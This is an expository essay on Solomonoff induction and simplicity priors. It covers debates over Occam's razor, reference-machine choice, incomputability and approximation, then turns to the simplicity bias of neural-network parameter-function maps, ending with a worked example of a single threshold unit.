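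Solomonoff's method gives more probability to simple continuations of the data, and his theorem proves that the method is reliable. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) examines the argument that a preference for simplicity therefore leads to the truth, and concludes that this argument does not justify Occam's razor. In Sterkenburg's view, M really embodies the assumption that the source is computable.

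The proofs above support him, because they require only that the true source have some positive weight. Under the usual weights, 2 to the power of minus the program length, suppose "all zeros" has weight 2⁻²⁰ and a hypothesis that predicts a fixed table of a million coin tosses followed by zeros has weight around 2^(−1,000,000). Swapping these two weights raises the regret bound for "all zeros" from 20 bits to about a million, but the bound is still finite, so the mixture remains reliable for every computable source.

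The swapped mixture is still a Solomonoff prior, as Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*. They show that two constructions yield exactly the same collection of priors, apart from a technicality about the empty string. One feeds coin flips to a universal machine. The other lists all lower semicomputable semimeasures and gives them any positive weights that are lower semicomputable and add up to at most 1.

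We have already seen that every universal machine defines such a mixture. To go the other way, we start with the weights and build a machine to match:

- Write each weight as a sum of powers of one half, so that 3/8 becomes 1/4 + 1/8.
- Give the hypothesis one codeword for each term, here one of two bits and one of three. The weights add up to at most 1, so there is room to choose codewords none of which is the beginning of another.
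- Let the machine read a codeword, find the hypothesis it stands for, and run that hypothesis's own machine on the remaining coin flips.

Coin flips produce one of the two codewords with probability 3/8, as required. The list includes every monotone machine, so the new machine is universal. For the swapped weights, this construction produces a machine on which the table of a million tosses has a short program, but the program is short only because someone gave the hypothesis a large weight.

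The coin does not need to be fair either, as Sterkenburg (2015) proves in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*. If the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, the six-bit program 111111 has probability 0.53 and the two-bit program 00 only 0.01, so shorter programs are no longer systematically more probable. But the collection of priors stays the same because, for each universal machine run on one coin, another universal machine produces the same prior from the other coin. Sterkenburg calls the combination of these results a representation theorem. He infers that the link with program length is a feature of one way of writing the priors rather than of the priors themselves.

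A prior can be dominant without being a universal mixture. For example, Wood and colleagues take a universal prior, change the probability of each possible first bit to exactly 1/2, and halve the probabilities of all longer strings. The result still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, with *c* half as large. But every universal mixture loses some probability at each step to programs that stop producing output, and this prior loses none at the first step, so it can't be a universal mixture. The convergence proof still applies to it. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra structure of Solomonoff's priors improves prediction.

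### The case for simplicity

Hutter replies that the weights must add up to at most 1, so at most 2ᵏ hypotheses can have a weight of 2^(−*k*) or more. With infinitely many hypotheses, all but a few must have very small weights, and the smaller a hypothesis's weight, the weaker its regret bound. Giving every hypothesis a positive weight ensures convergence in the long run, but how much data a predictor needs depends on which hypotheses get the large weights.

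Hutter argues that no effective scheme can improve on 2^(−K(ν)) by more than a constant factor. Let *w* be any lower semicomputable set of weights, and K(*w*) the length of the shortest program that approximates them from below. By the construction behind the coding theorem, that program can assign each hypothesis ν a codeword of about log₂(1/*w*(ν)) bits. One way to describe ν is then to give the program for *w*, followed by the codeword. Hence

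K(ν) ≤ log₂(1/*w*(ν)) + K(*w*) + constant,

which rearranges to

*w*(ν) ≤ 2^(K(*w*) + constant) × 2^(−K(ν)).

If the program for *w* has 500 bits, the new weights can improve the regret bound for any hypothesis by at most 500 bits plus a constant. So a scheme that greatly favours a complex hypothesis must itself be complex. In the swap, for example, a program that gives a large weight to one particular table of a million coin tosses has to contain the table.

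The swap also increases the regret against "all zeros" less than it seemed to. The ordinary mixture ξ is itself lower semicomputable, so it is on the list of hypotheses. Suppose its weight is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ and the swap doesn't change it. The swapped mixture is then at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ times ξ, and ξ is at least 2⁻²⁰ times "all zeros". The regret against "all zeros" is therefore at most 520 bits, whereas the bound from its own weight alone was a million bits.

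Sterkenburg proves a general version of this. Every universal mixture includes the mixture with weights 2^(−K) as one of its hypotheses. We can divide that hypothesis's weight among the hypotheses it contains, in proportion to 2^(−K). This changes no predictions, but each hypothesis then has at least a fixed fraction of its weight under Hutter's scheme. Young's stronger result is that even if "all zeros" is removed from the list, any positive lower semicomputable weights still produce a Solomonoff prior, as long as every universal mixture stays on the list.

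Hutter takes the bound on the weights as a reason to choose 2^(−K). Sterkenburg replies that the optimality of these weights is meaningless, because we can rewrite every universal mixture so that its weights are optimal in the same sense. He is right that this optimality can't single out one mixture as the best. But his proof also means that, up to a constant factor, every universal mixture has the preference for short programs, including those whose weights seem to ignore it.

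The constant can be so large that a universal prior predicts badly for a long time. For example, a prior could give a fair coin all the weight except 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and divide that remainder among all hypotheses in the usual way. This prior is a universal mixture and satisfies both theorems, yet on a string of zeros it predicts close to fifty-fifty for about the first thousand bits. The same construction works for any number larger than a thousand.

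Sterkenburg therefore showed that dominance is enough for reliability, and that Solomonoff's theorem gives no independent reason to believe simple hypotheses are more often true. Hutter showed that program length determines, up to a constant, the best regret bounds that any effective choice of weights can give across all hypotheses. Neither result shows that the data sources people encounter have short programs. If they all needed programs a billion bits long, M would still converge on each of them, but the theorem would give no useful guarantee about the first million observations.

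## Two limits on universality: the choice of machine and incomputability

Whether a source of data has a short program depends partly on the machine that runs the program. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own Solomonoff prior, and the theorems so far apply equally to all of them. A second difficulty is that no computer can calculate any of these priors exactly. Defenders of the theory reply that the choice of machine stops mattering once there is enough data, and that computers can approximate the priors. Each reply has some force, but it is hard to defend both at once.

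### The invariance theorem

For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant *c* such that

|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every string *x*.

This result, the invariance theorem, holds because U can run any program written for V if it is given a translator. K_U(*x*) is therefore at most K_V(*x*) plus the translator's length. The same holds with U and V swapped, and *c* is the length of the longer translator. For the same reason, the total log losses of the two Solomonoff priors differ by at most a constant.

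The constant depends on the machines but not on the data, and Sterkenburg points out that whether we choose the machines or the data first matters. If we fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero. But if the sequence comes first, as it does for anyone with a fixed body of data, we can find two machines whose complexities for it differ by any amount.

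Suppose each translator takes 1,000 bits, and two hypotheses have programs of these lengths:

| Machine | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| U | 100 bits | 1,100 bits |
| V | 1,100 bits | 100 bits |

U's prior favours A by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and V's favours B by the same factor. If A predicts only zeros and B tosses a fair coin, each observed zero doubles the odds in favour of A, so starting from V's prior, it takes 1,000 zeros to reach even odds. If each observation favoured A by only a hundredth of a bit, it would take 100,000 observations.

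Observations that both hypotheses predict equally well never change the odds between them. Suppose A now predicts zeros forever, and B predicts a million zeros followed by ones. After a million zeros, V still gives B 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of A. If these two hypotheses have nearly all the weight, and the next bit is another 0, V's log loss on that one prediction is about 1,000 bits.

Nelson Goodman made the same point in 1955 with the invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Neth (2022) calls machines like V "gruesome" in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. In Python, a two-line loop prints zeros forever, while printing ten zeros followed by ones takes a longer program with a counter. On a gruesome machine, the program that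 prints ten zeros followed by ones is shorter because the machine has different basic operations.

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short string and any continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation, but they regard this as a problem only for short strings. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, replies that "short" has no fixed meaning. For any finite amount of data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, some universal language ranks those hypotheses in any given order. He also doesn't think the natural machines can be justified by calling them simpler, because every language is the simplest by its own standard, as the only one that needs no translator.

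### Bad universal priors

A bad choice of machine can do more harm to an agent than to a predictor. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which uses a universal mixture to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

A "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however foolish. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The prior gives weight 1/2 to an environment that behaves just like an ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The ordinary mixture gets weight ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 1/1000, and this is enough to make the whole prior universal.

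While the agent follows the policy, the two parts of the prior make identical predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. If the agent deviates, it gets no reward with probability 1/(1 + ε), so its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. It therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than ε.

For example, suppose the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI then earns only a third of the rewards, and would do better by tossing a coin. An ordinary predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, and a hypothesis that gets the bit wrong loses weight. AIXI never sees what would have happened if it had departed from the policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

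They also construct a machine that first reads *m* random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's first *m* actions. An agent that cares only about the first *m* steps then has no reason to prefer any action. The machine is also bad for prediction because all its programs are longer than *m* bits, so the usual limit on the number of errors doesn't rule out an error at each of the first *m* steps.

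One might exclude such machines by requiring short translators to and from some ordinary machine. That would exclude the scrambling machine when *m* is large, since running the ordinary machine on it takes *m* extra bits. The requirement works less well against dogmatic priors. With ε = 1/1000, running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only about ten extra bits. The translator in the other direction may also be short, since the policy it has to describe may be as simple as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter object that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine.

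In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine. He imagined moving at random between universal machines, with a move being more likely when the translator between the two machines is shorter, and looked for a probability distribution over machines that these moves would leave unchanged. He found that no such distribution exists.

### Giving the machine what the learner knows

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting the learner's prior knowledge in front of the data. If the combined string contains most of science, it is long enough that the choice of machine should hardly affect predictions of what comes next. Similarly, Ebtekar and colleagues give the machine a second input tape, called an oracle, which holds everything the learner already has access to. Programs can look things up on this tape, so the prior favours programs that are short given this knowledge.

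They illustrate this with ways of specifying *Hamlet*. A stranger to the play needs the whole text, perhaps compressed, but someone who has memorised it needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". Similarly, if the learner already has an interpreter for a better programming language, a program needs to include only the interpreter's address on the tape, which may take a few bits instead of the 1,000 a translator would have taken.

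Let *q* be the contents of the oracle, M^q the Solomonoff prior with access to *q*, and μ a rival predictor with code *p*. The information that *p* holds about data *x*, beyond what is in *q*, is

MI^q(*p* : *x*) = log₂ ( M^(p,q)(*x*) / M^q(*x*) ),

where M^(p,q) has access to both *p* and *q*. This is the number of bits of log loss that M^q would save on *x* if someone gave it the rival's code. The main theorem is that M^q's regret against the rival is at most MI^q(*p* : *x*) plus a constant. The proof has four steps.

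1. The regret is log₂ (μ(*x*)/M^q(*x*)).
2. A machine with *p* on its oracle tape can run *p* with a short fixed program. M^p(*x*) is therefore at least a fixed fraction of μ(*x*), so the regret is at most log₂ (M^p(*x*)/M^q(*x*)) plus a constant.
3. That logarithm equals MI^q(*p* : *x*) − MI^p(*q* : *x*). The first term is what M^q would save by learning *p*, and the second is what M^p would save by learning *q*.
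4. A program can ignore information it does not need, so the second term is never below zero by more than a constant. Dropping it gives the theorem.

Suppose M^q loses 5,000 bits on the data, M^p loses 4,600, and the prior with both the rival's code and the learner's knowledge loses 4,300. Adding the rival's code to M^q then reduces the loss by 700 bits, and adding the learner's knowledge to M^p reduces it by 300. The rival can beat M^q by at most the difference, 400 bits, plus a constant. The simpler bound gives 700 bits.

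A second theorem limits how anyone could find a better rival. Suppose a procedure of *r* bits, with access to *q* and to coin flips, writes the rival's code. The code's expected information about the data is at most *r* bits plus a constant. The theorem also implies that the chance of exceeding this limit by *k* bits is at most 2^(−*k*). So a short procedure that starts from the learner's knowledge cannot reliably produce a much better predictor.

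I think this is the best available reply to the first limit, but it does not remove the choice of machine. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can build any finite oracle into another universal machine, whose ordinary Solomonoff prior is then M^q. The theorem's constants still depend on the reference machine that reads the oracle. If a gruesome machine needed 1,000 extra bits to query the oracle, the theorem would still hold, but with a constant large enough to hide the benefit. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend that people agree on a minimal machine that keeps the constants small. That is sensible advice, but it relies on people being able to recognise a reasonable machine.

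Predictions also depend on whether past data go on the oracle tape or at the start of the sequence. Suppose the past is a long run of zeros. If the run is part of the sequence, M's probability that the next bit is a 1 tends to zero as the run grows. If the run is on the oracle tape, the predictor starts a new sequence with the run as background information, and the probability of a 1 never falls below some fixed positive number. Starting a new sequence for each episode gives a separate regret bound for each one, but the bound on total regret is then multiplied by the number of episodes.

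Finally, the theorem compares M^q only with its rivals. The data may be so complex, given what the learner knows, that every available method predicts them badly. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, arguing that a learner's knowledge limits which predictors it can build but not what the world will do.

In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young instead puts a prior over the universal machines themselves. The predictor sees a dataset of separate sequences, and after each one it multiplies every machine's weight by the probability that machine assigned to the sequence. Machines that assign the data higher probability therefore gain weight, and the average excess loss per sequence tends to zero as the dataset grows. But someone still has to choose the prior over machines. Young proves that the resulting mixtures are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors, so choosing this prior leaves as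 much freedom as choosing a single machine.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The second limit goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for formal rules of inductive reasoning. In Sterkenburg's version, a universal method should meet two conditions. It should converge to the right predictions on every computable sequence, and it should itself be computable. No predictor can do both, because for any computable predictor we can construct a sequence that defeats it:

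1. Ask the predictor for its probability that the first bit is a 1.
2. If the answer is below 1/2, make the first bit a 1. Otherwise make it a 0.
3. Show the predictor that bit, ask about the next one, and apply the same rule. Repeat forever.

A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2, so it never converges to the right predictions. Its log loss is at least one bit at every step, while a predictor that computes the sequence has zero loss, so its regret relative to that predictor has no upper limit.

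A sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. For example, suppose a predictor starts by treating all biases of a coin as equally likely. After seeing *k* ones in *n* bits, it assigns probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to the next bit being 1.

| Bits so far | Probability given to a 1 | Next bit | Probability given to that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
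| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |

The result is 0101…, a simple alternating pattern. If we mix in the hypothesis that zeros and ones alternate, the new predictor will handle this sequence. But the new predictor is still computable, so another sequence defeats it.

M converges on every computable sequence, so it can't be computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) derives this directly from dominance. If M were computable, we could compute a sequence that defeats it by always choosing the next bit to which M gives the lower probability. If that sequence had weight 2⁻³⁰⁰ in the mixture, M would give every beginning of it a probability of at least 2⁻³⁰⁰. But each bit at least halves the probability, so after 301 bits it would be at most 2⁻³⁰¹, a contradiction.

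The sequence that defeats M therefore exists, but no program can produce it. It is still a counterexample to the theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues if the score is the number of wrong guesses. Always guessing the bit to which M gives the higher probability gets every bit of this sequence wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. These two rivals have tiny programs and so contain almost no information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally.

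### Why the predictions are harder to approximate

A computer can approximate M(*x*) from below, because its estimate only rises as it finds more programs that print *x*. But a prediction is the ratio M(*x*1)/M(*x*), which can rise or fall as the two estimates rise. Suppose the current estimates are 0.1 for M(*x*1) and 0.2 for M(*x*), so the prediction is 1/2. If the computer then finds programs of total weight 0.2 that continue *x* with a 0, the prediction drops to 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. Later discoveries could raise it again. A guaranteed lower bound on the ratio would require an upper bound on M(*x*), which this method never provides.

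Leike and Hutter proved that no method can avoid this, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose some program could approximate M's predictions from below.

1. Run it on longer and longer strings of ones until, for some string, its estimate for another 1 exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because "all ones" is computable and M converges on it.
2. The estimate is a lower bound, so M's true probability for a 1 also exceeds 1/2. Put a 0 there instead.
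3. Add ones again until the estimate next exceeds 1/2, and put another 0 there. This must also happen, since the string so far followed by ones forever is computable too. Repeat forever.

The resulting sequence is computable, but it contains infinitely many zeros to which M assigned a probability below 1/2. M would then fail to converge on a computable sequence, which is impossible.

M's predictions are only limit computable. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but they may rise and fall along the way, and a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as a minimum requirement for an ideal, since an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything that lacks it. Some variants of M don't meet this requirement. If we remove the programs that eventually stop producing output, the resulting prior is not limit computable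 for some universal machines.

Sterkenburg doubts that limit computability makes M usable. Anyone who uses M to predict has to stop the calculation at some point and use the current estimate. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Without such a rule, nobody can carry out the method.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that computable approximations to Solomonoff induction need not converge. Defenders who excuse incomputability by appealing to these approximations therefore can't also excuse the choice of machine by saying that all Solomonoff priors converge.

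The first excuse rests on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Suppose every event that has positive probability under one prior also has positive probability under a second. Then, with probability 1 under the first prior, the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any event shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Any two Solomonoff priors, once rescaled to remove the missing probability, meet this condition in both directions because each dominates the other.

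Two computable approximations may not meet this condition. By Putnam's argument, each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and the other may give that sequence positive probability. Neth then applies a result of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which implies that if the condition fails, one of the priors must give positive probability to polarisation, where shared evidence drives the two towards complete disagreement.

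For example, one person might be certain that a coin is fair, while another gives probability 1/2 to "all zeros" and 1/2 to a fair coin. If the coin keeps producing zeros, the second person becomes almost certain that a 1 will never appear. The first still gives this probability zero, since a fair coin is bound to produce a 1 eventually. Their disagreement about this therefore approaches the maximum, although they have seen the same data.

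One could restore convergence by accepting only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Neth answers that the accepted approximations would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid this kind of assumption.

The dilemma correctly shows that approximations can disagree forever, but it doesn't show that they would do so on ordinary data. How likely this is depends on the approximation. A crude predictor can fail on a sequence as simple as 0101…, as the coin statistician does. An approximation that mixes all programs within certain limits of length and running time learns every pattern those programs produce, so it can be defeated only by a sequence that none of them produces. Pseudorandom sequences are a more realistic worry for this kind of approximation. One approximation might have enough time to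 run the generator with the right key, while another does not. The first would learn to predict the sequence perfectly, and the second would keep giving each bit a probability of about 1/2.

### What counts as an approximation

Solomonoff described his theory in 1997 as a "gold standard" for prediction that practical methods could approach but never reach. Philosophers similarly defend ideals of rationality that no human could live up to. A computer can approach Solomonoff's ideal by running only programs up to a certain length, for a limited number of steps. As these limits grow, its estimates tend to M.

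Sterkenburg objects that every computable method approximates Solomonoff induction in this sense, for some choice of machine and limits. For any such method, even one that always assigns probability 0.6 to the next bit being 1, we can build a universal machine that gives it a very short code and gives every other method a code too long for the approximation to reach. Within those limits, the approximation is identical to that method. As the limits grow, it will tend to a Solomonoff prior, but we can't infer from this how well the method predicts now.

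He also finds the standard unhelpful as advice. Researchers can't use it to decide which Solomonoff prior to aim for or which of two approximations is better in the short term. Every computable approximation also loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. He thinks the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

His construction works because he chooses the machine to suit a method that is already given. If we fix an ordinary machine and the limits in advance, the claim that a method approximates Solomonoff induction has some content. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs in parallel and gives each *n*-bit program prefix a fraction 2^(−*n*) of the computing time. It competes with every predictor that is both short and fast, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the predictor's program.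 For a 100-bit program, the factor is about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, so the approximation is far from practical.

Computing M accurately enough to construct the sequence that defeats it would be far slower, because it requires waiting for even the slowest programs of a given length to finish. The waiting time grows faster than any computable function of the length. Among Turing machines with only five internal states and two symbols, the slowest one that ever stops takes 47,176,870 steps. One known machine with six states runs for far more steps than there are atoms in the universe before stopping.

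A useful claim of approximation therefore has to specify the machine, the limits on program length and running time, and the regret that remains against programs within those limits. Sterkenburg is right that we learn almost nothing from the word "approximation" without these details. We can use data from programs chosen in advance to test whether a particular predictor meets this standard.

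## Simplicity from parameter volume

Random weights are more likely to produce some functions than others, so a neural network has a prior even though it does not weigh programs by length. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) argues that this prior strongly favours simple functions, and that this is the main reason trained networks do well on new data. The argument uses a theorem that also covers systems as different as RNA folding and financial trading. The theorem shows that probable functions are simple, but it is weaker than the coding theorem because it does not rule out simple functions that are improbable.

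### The volume prior

The parameter-function map takes a setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged. The volume prior P(*f*) is the probability that randomly drawn weights make the network compute *f*. If the weights are uniform within a box, P(*f*) is the fraction of the box's volume where the network computes *f*. Researchers often draw weights from a bell curve centered at zero instead, which counts the volume near zero more heavily.

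The definition works best with finitely many inputs and outputs. A network that takes seven bits and returns one bit computes one of 2¹²⁸ functions, since its truth table lists one output bit for each of the 128 possible inputs. If the outputs were real numbers, a single exact function would usually have probability zero.

Here the weights correspond to the program and the architecture to the machine that runs it. Unlike some programs, a network always produces an output, so the probabilities sum to 1. The larger values of P(*f*) can be estimated by drawing weights at random and counting how often each function appears. A learner that draws random weights until they fit the training data would pick each function that fits with probability proportional to P(*f*). Gradient descent doesn't search this way, so only experiments can show how closely its results follow the volume prior.

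### Counting programs of one length

Volume can favour simplicity even if short programs get no extra weight. Suppose every program has exactly *L* bits and all 2ᴸ programs are equally likely. *From SLT to AIT*, an essay on how networks generalise, starts from this kind of prior. If the first *k* bits form a self-delimiting program that computes *f*, the machine ignores the remaining *L* − *k* bits, so they can be anything. At least 2^(*L*−*k*) programs therefore compute *f*, which is at least a fraction 2^(−*k*) of the total.

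With *L* = 1,000, a function that needs 50 bits has about 2⁹⁵⁰ versions, and one that needs 60 bits has about 2⁹⁴⁰, or 1/1,024 as many. Other programs may compute the same functions differently, but by the coding theorem they raise each total by at most a constant factor.

A network can leave weights free in a similar way. If a hidden unit's sum is negative on every input, the rule that replaces negative results with zero makes the unit's output always zero, and the weights leading out of it can take any value without changing the network's function. A function that needs fewer working units leaves more weights free. However, the number of units a function needs may have little to do with the length of its program. A program can repeat a step with a short loop, while a network without loops may need separate units for each repetition.

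### Why a probable output must be simple

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) avoid this difficulty in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* by working backwards from the probabilities. Their argument applies to any computable map with finitely many inputs, including a network whose weights have limited precision. Let P(*x*) be the probability that a random input produces output *x*.

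1. Given the map and the size of its input set, a short program can run the map on every input and count how often each output appears.
2. The program ranks the outputs from most to least probable and gives each a codeword. A standard code keeps the codeword for *x* within about one bit of log₂(1/P(*x*)), and no codeword is the beginning of another.
3. The codeword and this program together describe *x*. Given the map, *x* therefore has a description of at most log₂(1/P(*x*)) bits plus a constant.
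4. Without the map, the description has to include it, which adds K(map) bits.

Rearranging gives

P(*x*) ≤ 2^(−K(*x*) + K(map) + constant).

For example, at most a thousand outputs can have a probability of 1/1000 or more, so about ten bits are enough to identify one. The first step may take impossibly long, but running time does not affect K.

The bound is useful only if the map is much simpler than its outputs. Suppose it takes 500 bits to describe a network with seven binary inputs. Each truth table has only 128 bits, so its complexity is far below 500, and the bound exceeds 1 for every function and rules nothing out. With 20 inputs, the truth table has about a million bits, and 500 is small by comparison. Valle Pérez and colleagues rely on the network's description growing far more slowly than the truth table. For small networks the theorem is at best a guide, and Dingle and colleagues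 only conjecture that it applies approximately there.

Since K is incomputable, they replace it with an estimate K̃ and use the bound in the form

P(*x*) ≲ 2^(−*a*K̃(*x*) − *b*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on the output. Their usual estimate comes from the Lempel–Ziv compression method. It cuts a string into pieces, starting a new piece when it meets a pattern it hasn't seen before, so a repetitive string gives few pieces. The estimate is the number of pieces, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times the logarithm of the string's length. They list five conditions:

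- The map is simple compared with a typical output.
- It has many more inputs than outputs.
- It has many outputs.
- It is nonlinear.
- It does not produce many pseudorandom outputs, which look complex to a compression method.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that networks meet all five, although they call the last the least understood.

The first condition matters in practice. Dingle and colleagues built a map that multiplies a 32-bit input by a 32 × 32 table of random +1s and −1s, then writes a 0 for each negative result and a 1 for the rest. More than half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but an output's probability had no relation to its complexity. The table holds 1,024 random bits, far more than an output does, so it can make a complicated output common. When each row was a shifted copy of the first, the bias towards simplicity appeared, but only if the first row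 was simple. The condition also limits what the theorem implies about image classifiers. If *f* is a list of labels for particular photographs, the photographs are part of the map, so a probable labelling must be simple given the photographs, but it need not be simple on its own.

A map that meets the conditions may still have no bias, because the bound also holds when all outputs are equally probable. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument shows only that any strong bias must be towards simplicity, not that there is one.

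### How steep the bound is

The slope *a* determines how quickly the ceiling on probability falls as estimated complexity rises. Dingle and colleagues estimate it by assuming that the ceiling drops to the average probability, 1/N, at the most complex of the N outputs, so *a* equals log₂ N divided by the largest K̃. They set *b* to 0 by default. For the folded shapes of RNA molecules with 55 units, *a* was 0.32. At that slope, ten more bits of estimated complexity lower the ceiling about ninefold, compared with a roughly thousandfold drop in probability for ten more bits of K in the coding theorem. Part of the difference comes from the units, because the Lempel–Ziv estimate for a short string can exceed the string's own length.

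In *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map*, Hamzi and Dingle (2024) expected a slope of 1 for a simple equation with added noise but found slopes between 0.27 and 0.37. They suggest that too few samples or the noise may explain the gap. They also use "simplicity bias" for any loose inverse relation between complexity and probability, so finding simplicity bias does not necessarily mean that the probabilities closely match Solomonoff's weights.

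*How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) examined shapes that build themselves from cubes under random assembly rules. On a logarithmic scale, the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly in a straight line as complexity increased. This held in two and three dimensions and for three measures of complexity. The evidence is the straightness of the decline rather than the absence of points above the line, because the researchers fitted each line so that no plotted point lay above it.

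### Simple outputs that rarely appear

The coding theorem also has a lower bound, which holds because a universal machine can run the shortest program for any output. A weaker map may have no short input for a simple output, or no input at all. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) give examples of such "low complexity, low probability" outputs in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*. In one example, a machine with five internal states reads 30 bits and writes 30 bits. It rarely writes the simple string of fifteen zeros followed by fifteen ones, because it has too little memory to count to fifteen. In another, two symmetrical RNA shapes had the same estimated complexity, but one was about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer shape has several isolated bonds, which RNA does not easily form.

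Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) report in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* that such outputs occur in essentially every map they studied. Poor sampling can't be the whole explanation, since the outputs also appear when researchers run every possible input. A compression method that overlooks patterns can't be the whole explanation either, because it would make simple outputs look complex and put them above the ceiling instead of far below it.

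They also tested how well complexity alone predicts which of two outputs is more probable. When random inputs generated the pairs, the simpler output was more probable in 78–82% of cases across four maps, counting ties as coin tosses. When they drew pairs evenly from the outputs they had found, the range was 63% to 80%. The 63% figure came from the five-state machine, the only map they had sampled thoroughly.

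The first kind of pair gives better results because outputs far below the ceiling have little probability in total. Dingle and colleagues prove this by describing the inputs. Suppose the inputs are strings of *n* bits, and an output *x* is Δ bits below the ceiling, so its probability is 2^(−K(*x*)−Δ), where K(*x*) is the complexity of *x* given the map. Then 2^(*n*−K(*x*)−Δ) inputs lead to *x*. We can specify any one of them by describing *x* in K(*x*) bits and giving the input's position in the list of these inputs, which takes *n* − K(*x*) − Δ bits. The total is *n* − Δ bits, plus a constant. Only about one string in 2^Δ has a description that short, so all the outputs at least ten bits below the ceiling together have roughly a thousandth of the probability, up to a constant factor.

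A random draw will therefore usually land near the ceiling, but this doesn't help a learner whose target is one of the simple functions far below it.

### One threshold unit

The smallest interesting network is a single threshold unit with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each +1 or −1. It outputs 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is positive and 0 otherwise, where *b* is an adjustable number called the bias. We can draw *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* from any spherically symmetric distribution, such as three independent bell curves of equal width.

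There are 16 Boolean functions of two inputs. An AND-type function outputs one value for three of the four input pairs and the other value for the fourth, so OR is also AND-type. XOR, which is parity for two inputs, outputs 1 when the inputs differ.

| Functions | Number | When the unit computes one of them | P(*f*) for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 2 | *b* is larger in size than *w*₁ and *w*₂ together | 0.108 |
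| Copy or reverse one input | 4 | That input's weight is larger in size than the other two numbers together | 0.108 |
| AND-type | 8 | None of the three is larger in size than the other two together | 0.044 |
| XOR and its negation | 2 | Never | 0 |

XOR is impossible because it places contradictory requirements on *b*. The sums for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) must be positive, and they add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be positive. But the sums for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) also add up to 2*b*, and neither can be positive, so *b* cannot be positive.

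The other probabilities can be found geometrically, with (*w*₁, *w*₂, *b*) as a point in space. Multiplying all three numbers by the same positive factor leaves the unit's answers unchanged, so only the point's direction matters. Every direction is equally likely, so P(*f*) is the fraction of a sphere's surface on which the unit computes *f*. For each input pair, the unit's sum is zero on a plane through the sphere's centre. The four planes cut the surface into 14 patches.

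Each AND-type function has a triangular patch with three angles of arccos(1/3), about 70.5°. On a sphere of radius 1, the area of a triangle is the sum of its angles minus π, and the whole surface has area 4π. The probability of each AND-type function is therefore

*q* = (3 arccos(1/3) − π) / 4π ≈ 0.0439.

The other six patches are identical, because swapping *b* with one of the weights turns a constant into a function that copies or reverses an input. If *p* is the probability of each, then 6*p* + 8*q* = 1, so *p* ≈ 0.1082.

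This prior favours the constants and the single-input functions over AND, as a simplicity prior would. But it gives XOR zero probability, even though XOR's description is about as short as AND's. Adding a hidden layer makes XOR possible, so its probability also depends on the architecture.

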